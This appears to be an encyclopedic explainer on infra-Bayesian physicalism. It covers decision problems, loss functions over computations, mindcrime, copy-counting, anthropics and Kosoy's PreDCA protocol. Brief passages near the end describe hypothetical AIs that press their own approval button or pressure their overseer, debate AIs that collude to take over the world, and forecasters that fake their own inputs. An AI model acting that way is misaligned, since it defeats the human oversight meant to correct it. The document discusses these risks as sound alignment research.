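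Let the loss be the payout's shortfall, in thousands of dollars, from $1,001,000, the most the boxes could hold. The agent is totally ignorant of its own output, and under its hypothesis the predictor's forecast always matches that output. Restricting the transformed belief to each policy gives the following results.

| Policy | Opaque box | Payout the agent sees | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | full | $1,000,000 | 1 |
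| Two-box | empty | $1,000 | 1,000 |

The agent one-boxes because no mass falls on the case that makes two-boxing attractive, in which it takes both boxes and finds the opaque one full. The forecast and the choice depend on the output of the same program, so the agent can't suppose that one changes without the other.

One-boxing has a lower expected loss than two-boxing whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. For example, if the predictor is right 90% of the time, the expected loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,001 = 101 for one-boxing and 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900 for two-boxing.

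The case is more complicated if the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent. An IBP agent treats a simulated experience as being as real as any other. If the simulation continues until the simulated agent sees a payout, a selfish agent can accept the loss for the sake of a payout that occurs only in the simulation. Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artifact and think it should be avoidable for agents that aren't selfish.

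### Comparison with other decision theories

Evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news, also says to one-box. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an introduction to the older theory behind IBP, objected that the infra-Bayesian treatment of Newcomb's problem was just evidential decision theory with zero probability assigned to mistaken predictions. The reply was that the two agree on Newcomb's problem but recommend different actions in other problems.

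*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* works through several such cases in the older theory. In one, a house has a 1% chance of having termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner would pay. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends it. But an owner with a policy of paying expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while one with a policy of refusing expects to lose $10,000.

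In another case, a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average, even though paying looks pointless once the coin has landed heads.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two-box | one-box | one-box |
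| Termite letter | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Coin toss | refuse | refuse | pay |

The older theory fails on a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor adds the million only if it forecasts that the agent would one-box on seeing the money. It treats the forecast as unknown and rules out any case in which the agent contradicts it. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing, the million is missing, so the agent never sees it and cannot contradict the forecast by leaving the $1,000 behind. That forecast is therefore not ruled out and remains the worst case, so the agent gains nothing from being willing to one-box.

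Kosoy at first expected IBP to fail here too, but Ogren pointed out that it doesn't. An IBP policy directly determines what the agent's program would output if the agent saw the million, even if that never happens, and the forecast follows from that output. Kosoy concluded that an IBP agent one-boxes in a straightforward repeated version of this problem.

Ogren says more generally that IBP agents use functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) introduced in *Functional Decision Theory* as an alternative to causal and evidential decision theory. An agent using this theory treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that has the best results wherever that function is computed, including inside a predictor. Ogren adds that a causal version of IBP would be considerably more complicated because it would have to define time or causation.

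The description fits the examples so far, but under the fair definition an IBP agent can act differently from a fully updateless one. In a case Kosoy described, the agent presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent would one-box whichever button it pressed. An updateless agent commits to one-boxing in both cases and gets $1,000,000.

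Suppose the IBP agent's policy is to press A. A history in which it pressed B contains a choice that it doesn't make, so the policy doesn't specify what it would do next. In the worst case, it would two-box after pressing B, and the opaque box is empty whatever it does after pressing A. One-boxing would then get it nothing and two-boxing would get it $1,000, so it two-boxes.

In Kosoy's other case, the agent always sees a red light, but the predictor's decision depends on what the agent would do after seeing a green light and pressing a button. An updateless agent plans to one-box after green, so the predictor fills the box. After red, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. An IBP agent may two-box after either colour, because a memory of green would make it doubt all its assumptions about the world.

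Kosoy has argued that such losses can be acceptable if they allow an agent to learn. An agent that sees something its hypothesis rules out should drop that hypothesis, even if a predictor would reward it for carrying on as before. A predictor could also reward agents for always choosing the first option in alphabetical order, but that wouldn't make other agents irrational. A theory therefore needs some test of which problems are fair. The argument applies better to the green light, which the agent never sees, than to the two buttons, where the agent could easily have pressed B.

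A critic of the older theory objected more broadly that its answer to Newcomb's problem only returns what the user put in. The older theory often assigned infinite utility to an impossible case, such as two-boxing with a full box, so that an agent guarding against the worst case would ignore it. The critic asked why the user shouldn't exclude the case directly. Kosoy replied that contributions make the infinite utility unnecessary, since an impossible case can have zero mass.

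Kosoy mainly replied that the theory's value lies in learning. An ordinary learning agent can fail to reach the best result in repeated games of this kind, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches it if the game meets a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, this means that a bad policy must differ from the best one in some situation that arises under the bad policy. The critic wanted a learning agent to solve the remaining problems too. Kosoy suspected that an impossibility theorem rules this out, but hadn't proved one.

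The complaint applies more strongly to IBP. In the two-box example, the user supplies the link between the forecast and the agent's program, and the restriction to a policy only derives the consequences. IBP has no learning theorem of its own, so it can't yet guarantee that an agent would discover this link from experience.

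## Writing loss functions that refer to computations

The loss of a policy depends on the loss function L, which so far has been a short list of numbers made up for each example. A real agent would need an L that expresses what it wants, such as more paperclips. A function that counts the paperclips in each physical state works only for hypotheses that describe the world in terms that include paperclips. It is undefined for a hypothesis that describes only quantum fields.

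When an agent replaces its model of the world, its goal may have no clear meaning in the new model. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An IBP agent must deal with this problem before it discovers better physics, because it holds many hypotheses, each with its own Φ, and needs a loss under every one of them to make even its first decision.

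One remedy is to give each hypothesis a bridge rule for finding paperclips, but Kosoy and Appel reject this because it brings back the towel problem. Once a hypothesis contains such a rule, it takes only a few more bits to add that the fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red.

Another remedy is to score what the agent sees by the expected loss given those observations. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of the research programme that includes IBP, lists several problems with this. Suppose an agent cares how many people have malaria but sees only newspaper headlines. If the agent thinks 100 cases and 300 cases are equally likely after reading a headline, it scores the headline as 200, which is wrong either way. An agent guaranteed to do well by this score may therefore still do badly in the world it inhabits. Agents with different sensors would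 also have loss functions over different observations, so nobody could state that two of them want the same outcome.

### One domain for every hypothesis and every agent

The pairs (y, α) that the agent keeps after the bridge transform mean the same thing under every hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel therefore define the loss function L from the set of these pairs, elΓ, to the real numbers.

The pairs don't refer to cameras or motors either. A person and a robot can have exactly the same loss function, provided both use the same list R of programs. Kosoy and Appel count this as an advantage for AI alignment, because a loss function could then be easier to transfer from a user to an AI.

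Kosoy told a reader that IBP solves the problem of differing vocabularies by asserting that these pairs are the correct vocabulary. This stipulation leaves the user to express paperclips in terms of programs. Kosoy told Filan that one can do this by choosing a model of physics in which "paperclip" has a definition, and then valuing the computations that simulate a world with many paperclips. A selfish agent would value its own code running on an input such as a nice bath and tasty food. A more generous agent would value similar programs for other people, or one large program that represents a whole society.

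An agent with the first of these loss functions values a simulated paperclip as much as a steel one, so it has no reason to make steel paperclips if it can simulate paperclips using fewer resources.

### A selfish agent

A Cartesian loss function assigns a loss to each complete life, which is a sequence of actions and observations that lasts until a fixed time limit. Kosoy and Appel's Definition 3.1 converts it into a function of y and α:

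1. List the experienced histories. A history is on the list if the universe runs the agent's code at every stage of it, including the latest action, and the agent's computer has reported nothing false.
2. For each history on the list, find the complete life that continues it with the highest loss.
3. Take the lowest of the resulting numbers.

In symbols,

L_phys(y, α) = min_h max_d L(d),

where h ranges over the experienced histories and d over the complete lives that continue h.

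Suppose an agent boards a ship, finds out whether the crossing is calm or rough, and then acts once more. A complete life has a loss of 0.1 if the crossing is calm and 0.9 if it is rough. If the ship sinks before the agent finds out, the agent's life is cut short.

| What the universe runs | Worst continuation of each experienced history | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Boarding only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Boarding, then a calm crossing | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 |
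| Boarding, then a rough crossing | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 |

The list of histories includes the early stages of a life as well as its end, which is why the second row has two numbers. A longer history leaves fewer continuations open, so its worst continuation can't be worse than that of an earlier stage. The minimum therefore picks out the furthest point that a single life reached, and a life that runs to the time limit has its ordinary loss. (If several copies of the agent have different lives, the minimum picks the best-off copy.)

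The life that ends with boarding has a loss of 0.9 even if a calm crossing was almost certain, because the maximum ignores probabilities. The maximum also includes continuations that would require choices the agent would never make.

Dying is therefore never better than continuing to live, as the monotonicity principle requires. But a life that ends early can still be better than a different life that runs its full length. Suppose the loss is the fraction of an agent's ten days that are bad, counting missing days as bad. An agent that dies after six good days has a loss of 0.4, which is lower than the 0.5 of an agent that lives all ten days and has five bad ones.

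As with the fair definition, histories with false memories don't count, so a selfish agent can't lower its loss by arranging for a copy that falsely remembers nine wonderful days.

A selfish agent's loss function refers to the agent's own source code, so two selfish agents with identical tastes have different loss functions on the same domain, just as two people who each say "I want to be happy" want different things. Agents that want Alice to be happy can share one loss function, because it refers to Alice's code.

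### States that the agent never observes

Suppose a traveller waters a houseplant by remote control and can see only the level of the water tank. The traveller cares about the plant, so the loss has to depend on something the traveller can't observe. Kosoy and Appel's Definition 3.2 covers such cases by having the user supply a transition program T, an observation rule E, and a loss for every complete history of actions, observations and hidden states.

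Here the hidden state consists of the tank level and whether the plant is alive. T takes the current state, the traveller's action and "nature's action" (whether the day is hot), and outputs the next state. E takes the state and outputs the tank level. The loss is 0 if the plant is alive at the end and 1 if it is dead.

A history is admissible if it meets three conditions:

1. The part the traveller can see is an experienced history.
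2. Each observation is the one that E gives for the state.
3. Each new state is the output of T on the previous state and the two actions, in every computational universe in α.

The loss is again the minimum, over admissible histories, of the loss under the worst continuation. Suppose the tank display only plays a recording, and nothing in the world depends on T. Then no admissible history gets past the first state. The worst continuation ends with a dead plant, so the loss is 1. The traveller would see the same tank levels if the plant were thriving, but the loss would be different.

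Cartesian agents can also have losses over hidden states. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes giving such an agent a partial model of the world in the terms it cares about, and letting each hypothesis fill in the rest. The partial model may rule out some observations in advance, even though the world need not conform to the agent's values. In IBP, T is part of the definition of what the agent cares about, not an assumption about physics. If the world doesn't follow T, the agent finds that T isn't realised.

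Kosoy and Appel also mention a version in which T doesn't take the agent's action as an input. The agent then affects the hidden states only through its hypothesis, which links the outputs of its own code to the runs of T that the world contains.

### Gliders in the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a square grid. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Kosoy and Appel's Definition 3.3 gives a loss function for an agent that wants as many gliders as possible, even if it lives in a universe with different physics.

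For each number of steps t, a program Tₜ takes the contents of a block of cells and outputs the state of the central cell t steps later. In the Game of Life, the block measures 2t + 1 cells on each side. The definition considers finite patches of the automaton's spacetime, with every cell in the patch marked live or dead. A patch is admissible if it meets two conditions:

1. If the patch contains a cell at some time, it also contains every earlier cell that could have affected it.
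2. Each later cell has the state that the programs compute from the earlier ones, in every computational universe in α.

Without the first condition, a patch that covers only one moment would satisfy the second in any universe, because it contains no earlier cells to compare with. For example, a three-by-three block at step 4 marked with the shape of a glider would pass. Under the first condition, the patch must also include a five-by-five block at step 3, then blocks with sides of 7, 9 and 11 cells back to step 0. The patch then has 285 cells, and the universe has to realise the computations that connect them. Cells at step 0 have no past and pass automatically, so a sensible loss function would count only gliders that have moved.

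Each admissible patch gets the highest loss of any complete grid history that agrees with it, and the overall loss is the lowest of these values. Everything outside a patch therefore counts as if it contained no gliders.

As written, the definition doesn't count how many gliders the universe runs. The programs take the contents of a block as input, but not its position. If the universe runs one glider, a patch with any number of identical gliders far apart also passes, because each needs only computations that the universe has already run. If the loss is 1/(1 + n) for n gliders, running one glider is therefore enough to bring it arbitrarily close to 0. The agent has no reason to run a second isolated glider, though it still has a reason to run new patterns, such as collisions between gliders, if its loss function rewards them. This is an odd result for an agent that wants many gliders, though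 it extends IBP's general indifference to copies.

### Diamonds

An AI that tries to make as much diamond as possible is a standard test case for goals about the physical world. The Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* describes two obstacles. We may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since protons contain quarks and quarks might contain something else. Even if we did, we might not be able to find the diamonds in the AI's model of its environment.

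Kosoy and Appel treat a theory of physics as something like a cellular automaton. The user chooses a theory in which "diamond" has a definition and writes programs that simulate that theory. A history with diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the computations that lead from the history's initial conditions to the diamonds. Kosoy and Appel use Knightian uncertainty for any dynamics the theory leaves unspecified.

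The user could define diamond by its hardness and chemical behaviour in classical physics, or by its molecular structure in quantum mechanics. The two definitions might agree in our universe but disagree in another. The Twin Earth thought experiment, about a planet with a liquid that resembles water but has a different chemical composition, is a similar case from philosophy. Kosoy and Appel say that neither definition is the right one and that the user has to pick.

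This removes the need to know what protons consist of, because the loss function refers to a program in the chosen theory rather than to particular particles. But the bridge transform can detect that program in a hypothesis only if the hypothesis specifies how the quarks would have differed if the program's output had been different. The difficulty of translating quarks into diamonds has moved from the loss function to the agent's belief about physics and mathematics, which the agent still has to acquire.

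Kosoy and Appel don't know what to do if the chosen theory is random. The definition requires a program to output one particular next state, and a random theory doesn't determine one. The program could output probabilities instead, but the output "the crystal survives with probability 1/2" is the same whether or not the crystal survives. The program could also take random bits as an extra input, just as T takes nature's action. An agent could then run it on hand-picked bits that produce diamonds by an extremely unlikely accident, and would get full credit under the definition.

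### Agreement with Cartesian agents

If a world really has a sharp line between an agent and its environment, the new loss should agree with the old one. Kosoy and Appel set themselves this test, and the selfish loss function passes it for ordinary causal environments, where what the agent observes depends on what it has already done and not on what it would do in other circumstances.

A Cartesian hypothesis can be stated in IBP's terms by letting the programs be the agent's code on each possible history and the physical states be complete lives. The agent is totally ignorant of its own policy, and the environment determines how likely each life is under each policy. In the ship example, if the crossing is calm with probability 0.8, a Cartesian agent that boards has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

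In IBP, if the crossing is calm, the largest manifest set contains every policy that takes the actions in that life, including policies that would behave differently on a rough crossing. The agent's response to a rough crossing is therefore not realised, only the calm life is experienced, and the loss is 0.1. By the same reasoning, a rough crossing has a loss of 0.9, so the expected loss is again 0.26. By Corollary 4.3, the two figures agree for every policy and every causal environment, including environments that leave some probabilities unspecified.

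Corollary 4.5 extends the result to an agent with a computer that can run other programs, as long as the outputs of those programs don't restrict which policies the agent can choose. The bridge transform may not determine which of these programs the world runs, and its answer lies between two extremes: the world runs all of them, or it need not run any. A selfish agent's loss is the same at both extremes, because it depends only on the histories the agent itself experiences.

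The agreement fails if somebody simulates a selfish agent in a situation that never actually arises, as a predictor might in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a landlord has a good flat and a shabby one, and offers the good flat only to tenants who would keep it tidy. To find out whether the agent would, the landlord simulates its whole life in the good flat. A life there has a loss of 0.3 if the agent tidies and 0.2 if it doesn't, while a life in the shabby flat has a loss of 0.8.

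| Policy for the good flat | Loss in the simulated life | Loss in the actual life | Cartesian loss | Selfish IBP loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Don't tidy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The Cartesian calculation favours tidying. The selfish IBP agent doesn't tidy, since the universe then runs a comfortable life inside the landlord's computer. The agent's loss is the minimum over the lives the universe runs, so the life in the shabby flat doesn't affect it. Someone who regards simulated experience as real might accept that the simulated life counts, but it is harder to accept that it completely cancels the other one.

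Kosoy and Appel suggest two ways to avoid this problem. The first works if the predictor always stops its simulations early. Suppose the landlord stops as soon as the agent has decided whether to tidy, and the worst way such a life could continue has a loss of 1. The untidy agent's simulated life then has a loss of 1, so the minimum is the shabby flat's 0.8, and tidying is the better policy again. They also suggest a loss function that isn't selfish and counts only copies in "baseline reality". They left the details for later, and it is not obvious how to write such a function when the loss can't depend on which hardware runs a program. Requiring the universe to run the agent's surroundings too, as in the houseplant example, might exclude a predictor that simulates only the agent.

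### Harm done by simulating people

An AI could predict how somebody will react to bad news by simulating that person in detail. If the simulation is detailed enough, it may itself be a person who receives bad news. Arbital's *Mindcrime* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the term "mindcrime" for harm that an AI does within its own thinking. The article also mentions simulated alien civilisations and parts of the AI's own mind that turn out to be conscious.

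An earlier proposal was to test programs before running them. Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* describes a test that returns 1 for every person and may return either 0 or 1 for anything else. An AI that runs only programs for which the test returns 0 never simulates a person, although it may refuse to run many harmless programs. Such a test is appealing because its designers would only need to recognise some programs that are definitely not people, which wouldn't require a full theory of consciousness.

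IBP needs no separate rule about simulations, because suffering in the AI's own processor counts the same as suffering in a brain. Ogren therefore says that IBP handles mindcrime by default. The agent can still predict roughly how a person will react, because a rough prediction leaves most of the details of the reaction unrealised.

The default depends on a loss function that already identifies which programs amount to suffering, and writing one may be as hard as writing Yudkowsky's test. The default also requires the conservative bridge transform, because under the liberal version an agent can't prefer that a program not run. IBP doesn't count copies, so an exact replay of suffering that has already happened somewhere adds nothing to the loss. For example, the loss wouldn't penalize an AI for perfectly simulating the worst day of a historical person's life, however many times it did so.

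Ogren worries that fear of mindcrime may interfere with learning. An agent learns about mathematics by running programs whose results it doesn't know, and a program it hasn't examined might contain somebody in distress. The kind of learning guarantee that Kosoy described to Filan assumes that running a program incurs no loss in itself, which is false for an agent that cares about what happens inside the programs it runs.

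As a possible remedy, Ogren suggests making the agent unconcerned about mindcrime on a single trusted computer. This gives up the protection where the AI is most likely to simulate people. The exemption would also be hard to confine to that computer, because the manifest set records that a computation is realised but not where. If the agent ignores a person's suffering on the trusted computer, it has to ignore exactly the same suffering anywhere else.

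## How copies are counted

A manifest set doesn't record how many times a computation was run. If eighty calculators all work out 7×9, they rule out the same computational universes as one calculator would, so the manifest set and any loss that depends on it are the same.

The same holds for eighty servers that all run one mind on one input. Kosoy told Filan that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers running an AI in separate rooms seem to be two copies of it, and presumably still are if they are moved into the same room. But an engineer could replace them with a single computer that computes every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. It is hard to say whether that is still two copies, or whether a computer with thick wires contains more copies than one with thin wires. On Kosoy's account, a hypothesis can predict only that the agent exists, that it doesn't,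 or that it exists with some probability.

Extra machines still matter as backups, because they make it more certain that a program is realised, though they can't make it realised more than once. Suppose a printer prints a program's one-digit output with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the page blank. By the total variation formula, the greatest mass on "not realised" is 0.5. With two independent printers, the pages look the same for different outputs only if both printers fail, so the maximum drops to 0.25. With ten printers it is about 0.001.

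In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. His argument is partly ethical. If they had only one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and there would seem to be no moral objection to it. He also argues that unreliable or partly parallel hardware can produce a fractional number of identical experiences. IBP has fractions too, but they are probabilities, so they can't exceed one. Bostrom works out what his answer implies for someone who thinks that minds are computations, so a person can accept that premise of IBP and still count copies.

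The number of copies matters in IBP only if it is built into the programs. Giving each copy's program a serial number as an extra input isn't enough. If the program's output doesn't depend on the serial number, then under a hypothesis that includes this fact, all the numbered versions are realised if any one of them is.

A program that simulates a whole region and outputs the number of people in pain would work better, because "eighty" and "one" are different outputs. The loss function could then depend on which output the universe realises. But whoever writes the program must decide what counts as a separate person, including when two servers share a room or one computer does everything twice.

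### Copies that lead different lives

Copies with different inputs are different computations, and the manifest set distinguishes them. If a universe runs an agent's code once with input from a red room and once with input from a green room, the hypothesis predicts both that the agent will see red and that it will see green. It doesn't assign a probability to "I" being one copy rather than the other.

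The selfish loss function of 2021 takes the lowest loss among the lives that the universe runs, so making another copy never raises the overall loss. If one copy's life has a loss of 0.2 and another's has a loss of 0.8, the overall loss is 0.2. A third copy with a loss of 0.9 leaves it at 0.2, and one with a loss of 0.1 lowers it to 0.1.

This makes duplication different from a gamble. Suppose an agent can have a dull life with a loss of 0.4, toss a fair coin to get a life with a loss of either 0.2 or 0.8, or split into two copies that live one of those lives each. The coin has an expected loss of 0.5 and the split has a loss of 0.2, so the agent ranks the split first, the dull life second and the coin last. It would also give up nothing to reduce the worse-off copy's loss from 0.8 to 0.3, since the split's loss would still be 0.2.

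Kosoy and Appel call this definition somewhat arbitrary, but they regard the monotonicity principle behind it as fixed. The next table compares the definition with some other ways of combining losses between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Copies at 0.2 and 0.8 | With a third copy at 0.9 | Obeys the monotonicity principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-off copy | 0.2 | 0.2 | yes |
| Product of the losses | 0.16 | 0.144 | yes |
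| Average | 0.5 | 0.63 | no |
| Worst-off copy | 0.8 | 0.9 | no |
| Sum | 1 | 1.9 | no |

The last three rules don't work with the liberal version, because it always leaves open the possibility that more copies are running. The conservative version works with all five, and Ogren mentions this freedom as one of its advantages for selfish agents with several copies. An agent that uses the average would choose the dull life over the split, as many people would.

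Even these rules count only distinct lives. Suppose 99 copies have exactly the same pleasant life, with a loss of 0.2, and one copy has a life with a loss of 0.8. The average over distinct lives is 0.5. If each of the 99 copies sees a different number painted on its wall, all 100 lives are distinct and the average drops to about 0.21. That seems too large an effect for such a small change. A loss function could give less weight to lives that closely resemble each other, but this would require a measure of resemblance, which IBP doesn't supply.

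### How copies affect belief and choice

An IBP agent is updateless, so it can't use its own existence as evidence in the usual way, but its existence does affect how much each hypothesis matters to its choice. If a universe doesn't run the agent and nothing else there depends on the agent's code, every policy has the same loss. Kosoy told Filan that the agent can more or less ignore such a universe.

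For example, a robot might have two theories of how it came to exist, each with prior weight 0.5. The universe runs the robot's code with probability 0.9 under the factory theory and 0.1 under the accident theory. The robot has to choose between two sockets. Socket A charges it under the factory theory and damages it under the accident theory, and socket B does the reverse. The loss is 0.2 if the robot is charged, 0.8 if it is damaged and 1 if it never runs.

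| | Factory theory | Accident theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socket A | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Socket B | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82 | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92 | 0.87 |

The choice of socket changes the loss by 0.54 under the factory theory and by 0.06 under the accident theory. The factory theory therefore has nine times the influence on the policy, although the two theories have equal prior weight. The robot chooses socket A, and would choose B only if the advantage of B under the accident theory were more than nine times the advantage of A under the factory theory. A Bayesian who updated on being alive would give the theories probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and make the same choice. In this way, IBP lets an agent favour a theory that explains the agent's existence, such as evolution.

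At the other extreme, a universe may be so large or varied that it runs the agent on every possible history. Suppose an agent presses a left or right button and then finds itself in a warm room, with a loss of 0.2, or a cold one, with a loss of 0.8. An ordinary hypothesis says that left leads to the warm room and right to the cold one, while under a crowded hypothesis the universe runs the agent in both rooms whichever button it presses.

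| The loss depends on | Hypothesis | Press left | Press right |
|---|---|---|---|
| the room | ordinary | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| the room | crowded | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| the button | ordinary | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| the button | crowded | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the agent cares about the room, the crowded hypothesis has no influence, because some copy ends up warm under any policy. Averaging over the two lives wouldn't help, since the average is 0.5 for both buttons. Kosoy and Appel welcome this result, because a hypothesis on which the agent observes everything predicts nothing. The last row shows an exception they note, a loss function that depends only on the agent's actions. The policy still matters in that case, because all the copies run the same code and press the same button. Kosoy and Appel call such loss functions contrived.

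The result is less welcome when the agent cares about other people. If the universe is large enough to contain every possible episode of suffering, then by IBP's standards nobody can add to the suffering or reduce it. The agent behaves sensibly only because it focuses on hypotheses in which the universe is smaller.

One critic of the monotonicity principle would drop the assumption that repeated experiences add less and less to the total. The critic argues that a big universe may contain many tortures and many ice creams, but avoiding one more torture is worthwhile however many others exist. The critic concedes that IBP would need reworking, since it relies on a strong form of the assumption. The reworked theory would have to replace the manifest set with something that records how often a computation runs, and then answer Kosoy's question about the servers.

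### Comparison with anthropic reasoning

Anthropic reasoning is the study of what people may infer from the fact that they exist and observe what they do. Two of its rules depend on counting observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were chosen at random from all observers of some kind. Under the self-indication assumption, they give a hypothesis more weight in proportion to the number of observers who would be in their exact situation if it were true. Under IBP, the number of such observers doesn't matter as long as there is at least one.

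The table compares how strongly each approach favours hypothesis A over hypothesis B when the two have equal prior weight. For IBP, the figures measure influence on policy, assuming the stakes are equal under both hypotheses.

| Hypotheses A and B | Self-sampling | Self-indication | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observer exists with probability 0.9, or with probability 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
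| One copy of the observer, or ten identical copies, and nobody else | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 1 |
| 200 billion humans will ever live, or 200 trillion | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The last row covers the Doomsday Argument. Somebody who is roughly the hundred-billionth human has a far more typical position in a short history than in a long one, so self-sampling favours an early end to humanity. An IBP agent does not draw this conclusion, because both histories run its code on what it has seen so far, however many people come later.

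The self-indication assumption also has the awkward consequence that a philosopher could conclude, without any experiment, that the universe is almost certainly the larger of two candidates because the larger one contains a trillion times as many observers. IBP avoids this if both candidates are certain to contain the agent. Otherwise, it can still favor the larger universe, which has more chances to produce the agent.

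Suppose each planet independently has a one-in-a-million chance of running this agent with exactly these memories. A universe with 1,000 planets then has a probability of about 0.001 of containing the agent, and one with 10,000 planets has a probability of about 0.01. The larger universe has ten times the influence, as it would under the self-indication assumption. Universes with 10 million and 100 million planets are both almost certain to contain the agent, so their influence is nearly equal. An agent with years of detailed memories is so unlikely to arise on any given planet that infra-Bayesian physicalism and the self-indication assumption could agree even for enormous universes. Beyond that size, a universe begins to run the agent on every history as well, and its influence falls.

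The standard test case is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, wake her again on Tuesday after erasing her memory of Monday. Each time she wakes, she guesses how the coin landed. Philosophers disagree about whether her probability for heads should be 1/2 or 1/3.

For an IBP agent, the answer depends on how a correct guess is rewarded. Suppose a correct guess immediately earns her a chocolate, and her loss is 0 if she tastes one and 1 if she doesn't. The two wakings after tails are identical and count once, so either guess has an expected loss of 0.5. Suppose instead that each correct guess puts a pound in a jar that she opens on Wednesday, and her loss is 1 for an empty jar, 0.6 for one pound and 0.2 for two. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 for guessing heads and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2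 = 0.6 for guessing tails. The second waking matters in this case because it changes what she sees on Wednesday.

Kosoy has also written about counting minds within the older infra-Bayesian theory, where the agents are Cartesian. In one example, a population of robots alternates between moving and pressing a button. Each move takes a robot to a red or green room with equal probability. Button A then duplicates every robot in a red room, and button B duplicates every robot in a green one. If the robots always press A, about two thirds of the moves in a typical robot's history led to red rooms. If they always press B, about one third did. The odds that a move leads to red therefore seem to depend on what the robot does afterwards, which can't happen in an ordinary Bayesian model of an environment.

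An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe this situation by leaving open when somebody picks a robot from the population and reads its memories. Kosoy argues that the average robot could learn this hypothesis and would eventually do about as well as it can, though whether it reaches the true optimum still needed checking. The same should hold for any fixed way of weighting the copies, so a theory of knowledge needn't choose one correct way to count minds. Identical robots count separately in this model, whereas in IBP they are one computation.

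## Using the method to identify humans and their values

In the examples so far, somebody wrote the agent's loss function in advance. Nobody can write one that covers everything people care about, so an AI that serves people has to learn much of it from them. Most plans give the AI a channel for this, such as a camera or a button that a person presses to signal approval. A capable AI could then score well by pressing the button itself or by pressuring the person who presses it.

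Kosoy proposed a protocol without such a channel. An IBP agent's hypotheses describe a whole universe, and people appear in them as programs that the universe was running before anyone switched the AI on. If the AI can identify those programs and infer their goals, it can adopt those goals. Its designers don't have to describe a human body or specify which pixels show the user's face. Kosoy also thinks that "agent" and "value" are natural concepts, so an instruction to find another agent and pursue its goals may be easier to state exactly than a narrow task, such as copying a strawberry cell by cell and then stopping.

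Kosoy thinks IBP agents are a poor fit for most other safety methods. In debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge, so if one has loss function L, the other has −L. The 2021 version of IBP requires both functions to satisfy the monotonicity principle. This is only possible if realising more computations doesn't change L at all, so the AIs can't have opposite preferences about which computations the universe runs. Kosoy expects the debaters to take over the world together and run each debater's code on the input "I won the debate".

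An AI whose goal is accurate forecasting would also run itself on fake inputs that show its forecasts to be perfect. The conservative transform permits opposed loss functions, but the AI would still have this incentive because simulated observations still count as real. An AI with its user's values would fake its inputs only if the user wanted that.

### The protocol in outline

Kosoy published the first outline in 2022 under the name Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA). The AI works through these steps for each hypothesis in its prior:

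1. Apply the bridge transform and list the realised programs.
2. Measure how much each program behaves like an agent, and infer its utility function (a loss function with the sign reversed, which the agent tries to keep high).
3. Keep the precursors, which are the agents that could have acted so that the AI never ran.
4. Discard the hypothesis if a precursor looks like a hostile simulator.
5. Decide which of the remaining precursors are human.

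The AI then follows a policy that serves the combined utility functions of those humans. Different people's utility functions have no common scale, and neither do the results from different hypotheses, so the AI has to normalise them, by a method Kosoy left open. Alternatively, the AI could choose the policy by a vote among the hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities.

### Measuring agents and inferring their goals

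The score in the second step comes from Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.6. Let G be a program, G* the policy that its code actually implements, and ξ (xi) a baseline distribution over policies. The program's physicalist intelligence, relative to a prior ζ and a loss function L, is

g(G | ξ, ζ, L) = −log Pr_{π∼ξ}[L_pol(π, ζ) ≤ L_pol(G*, ζ)].

The probability is the chance that a policy drawn at random from ξ does at least as well as the program. With base-2 logarithms, a program scores 3 if one in eight random policies does at least as well, and 10 if one in 1,024 does. If no random policy does as well, the score is infinite.

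An older measure by Legg and Hutter averages a policy's performance over all computable environments. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that this measure depends heavily on the choice of programming language and assumes that the agent observes a reward. People don't receive a reward that an AI could read off, so the AI has to test how well each of many possible utility functions fits.

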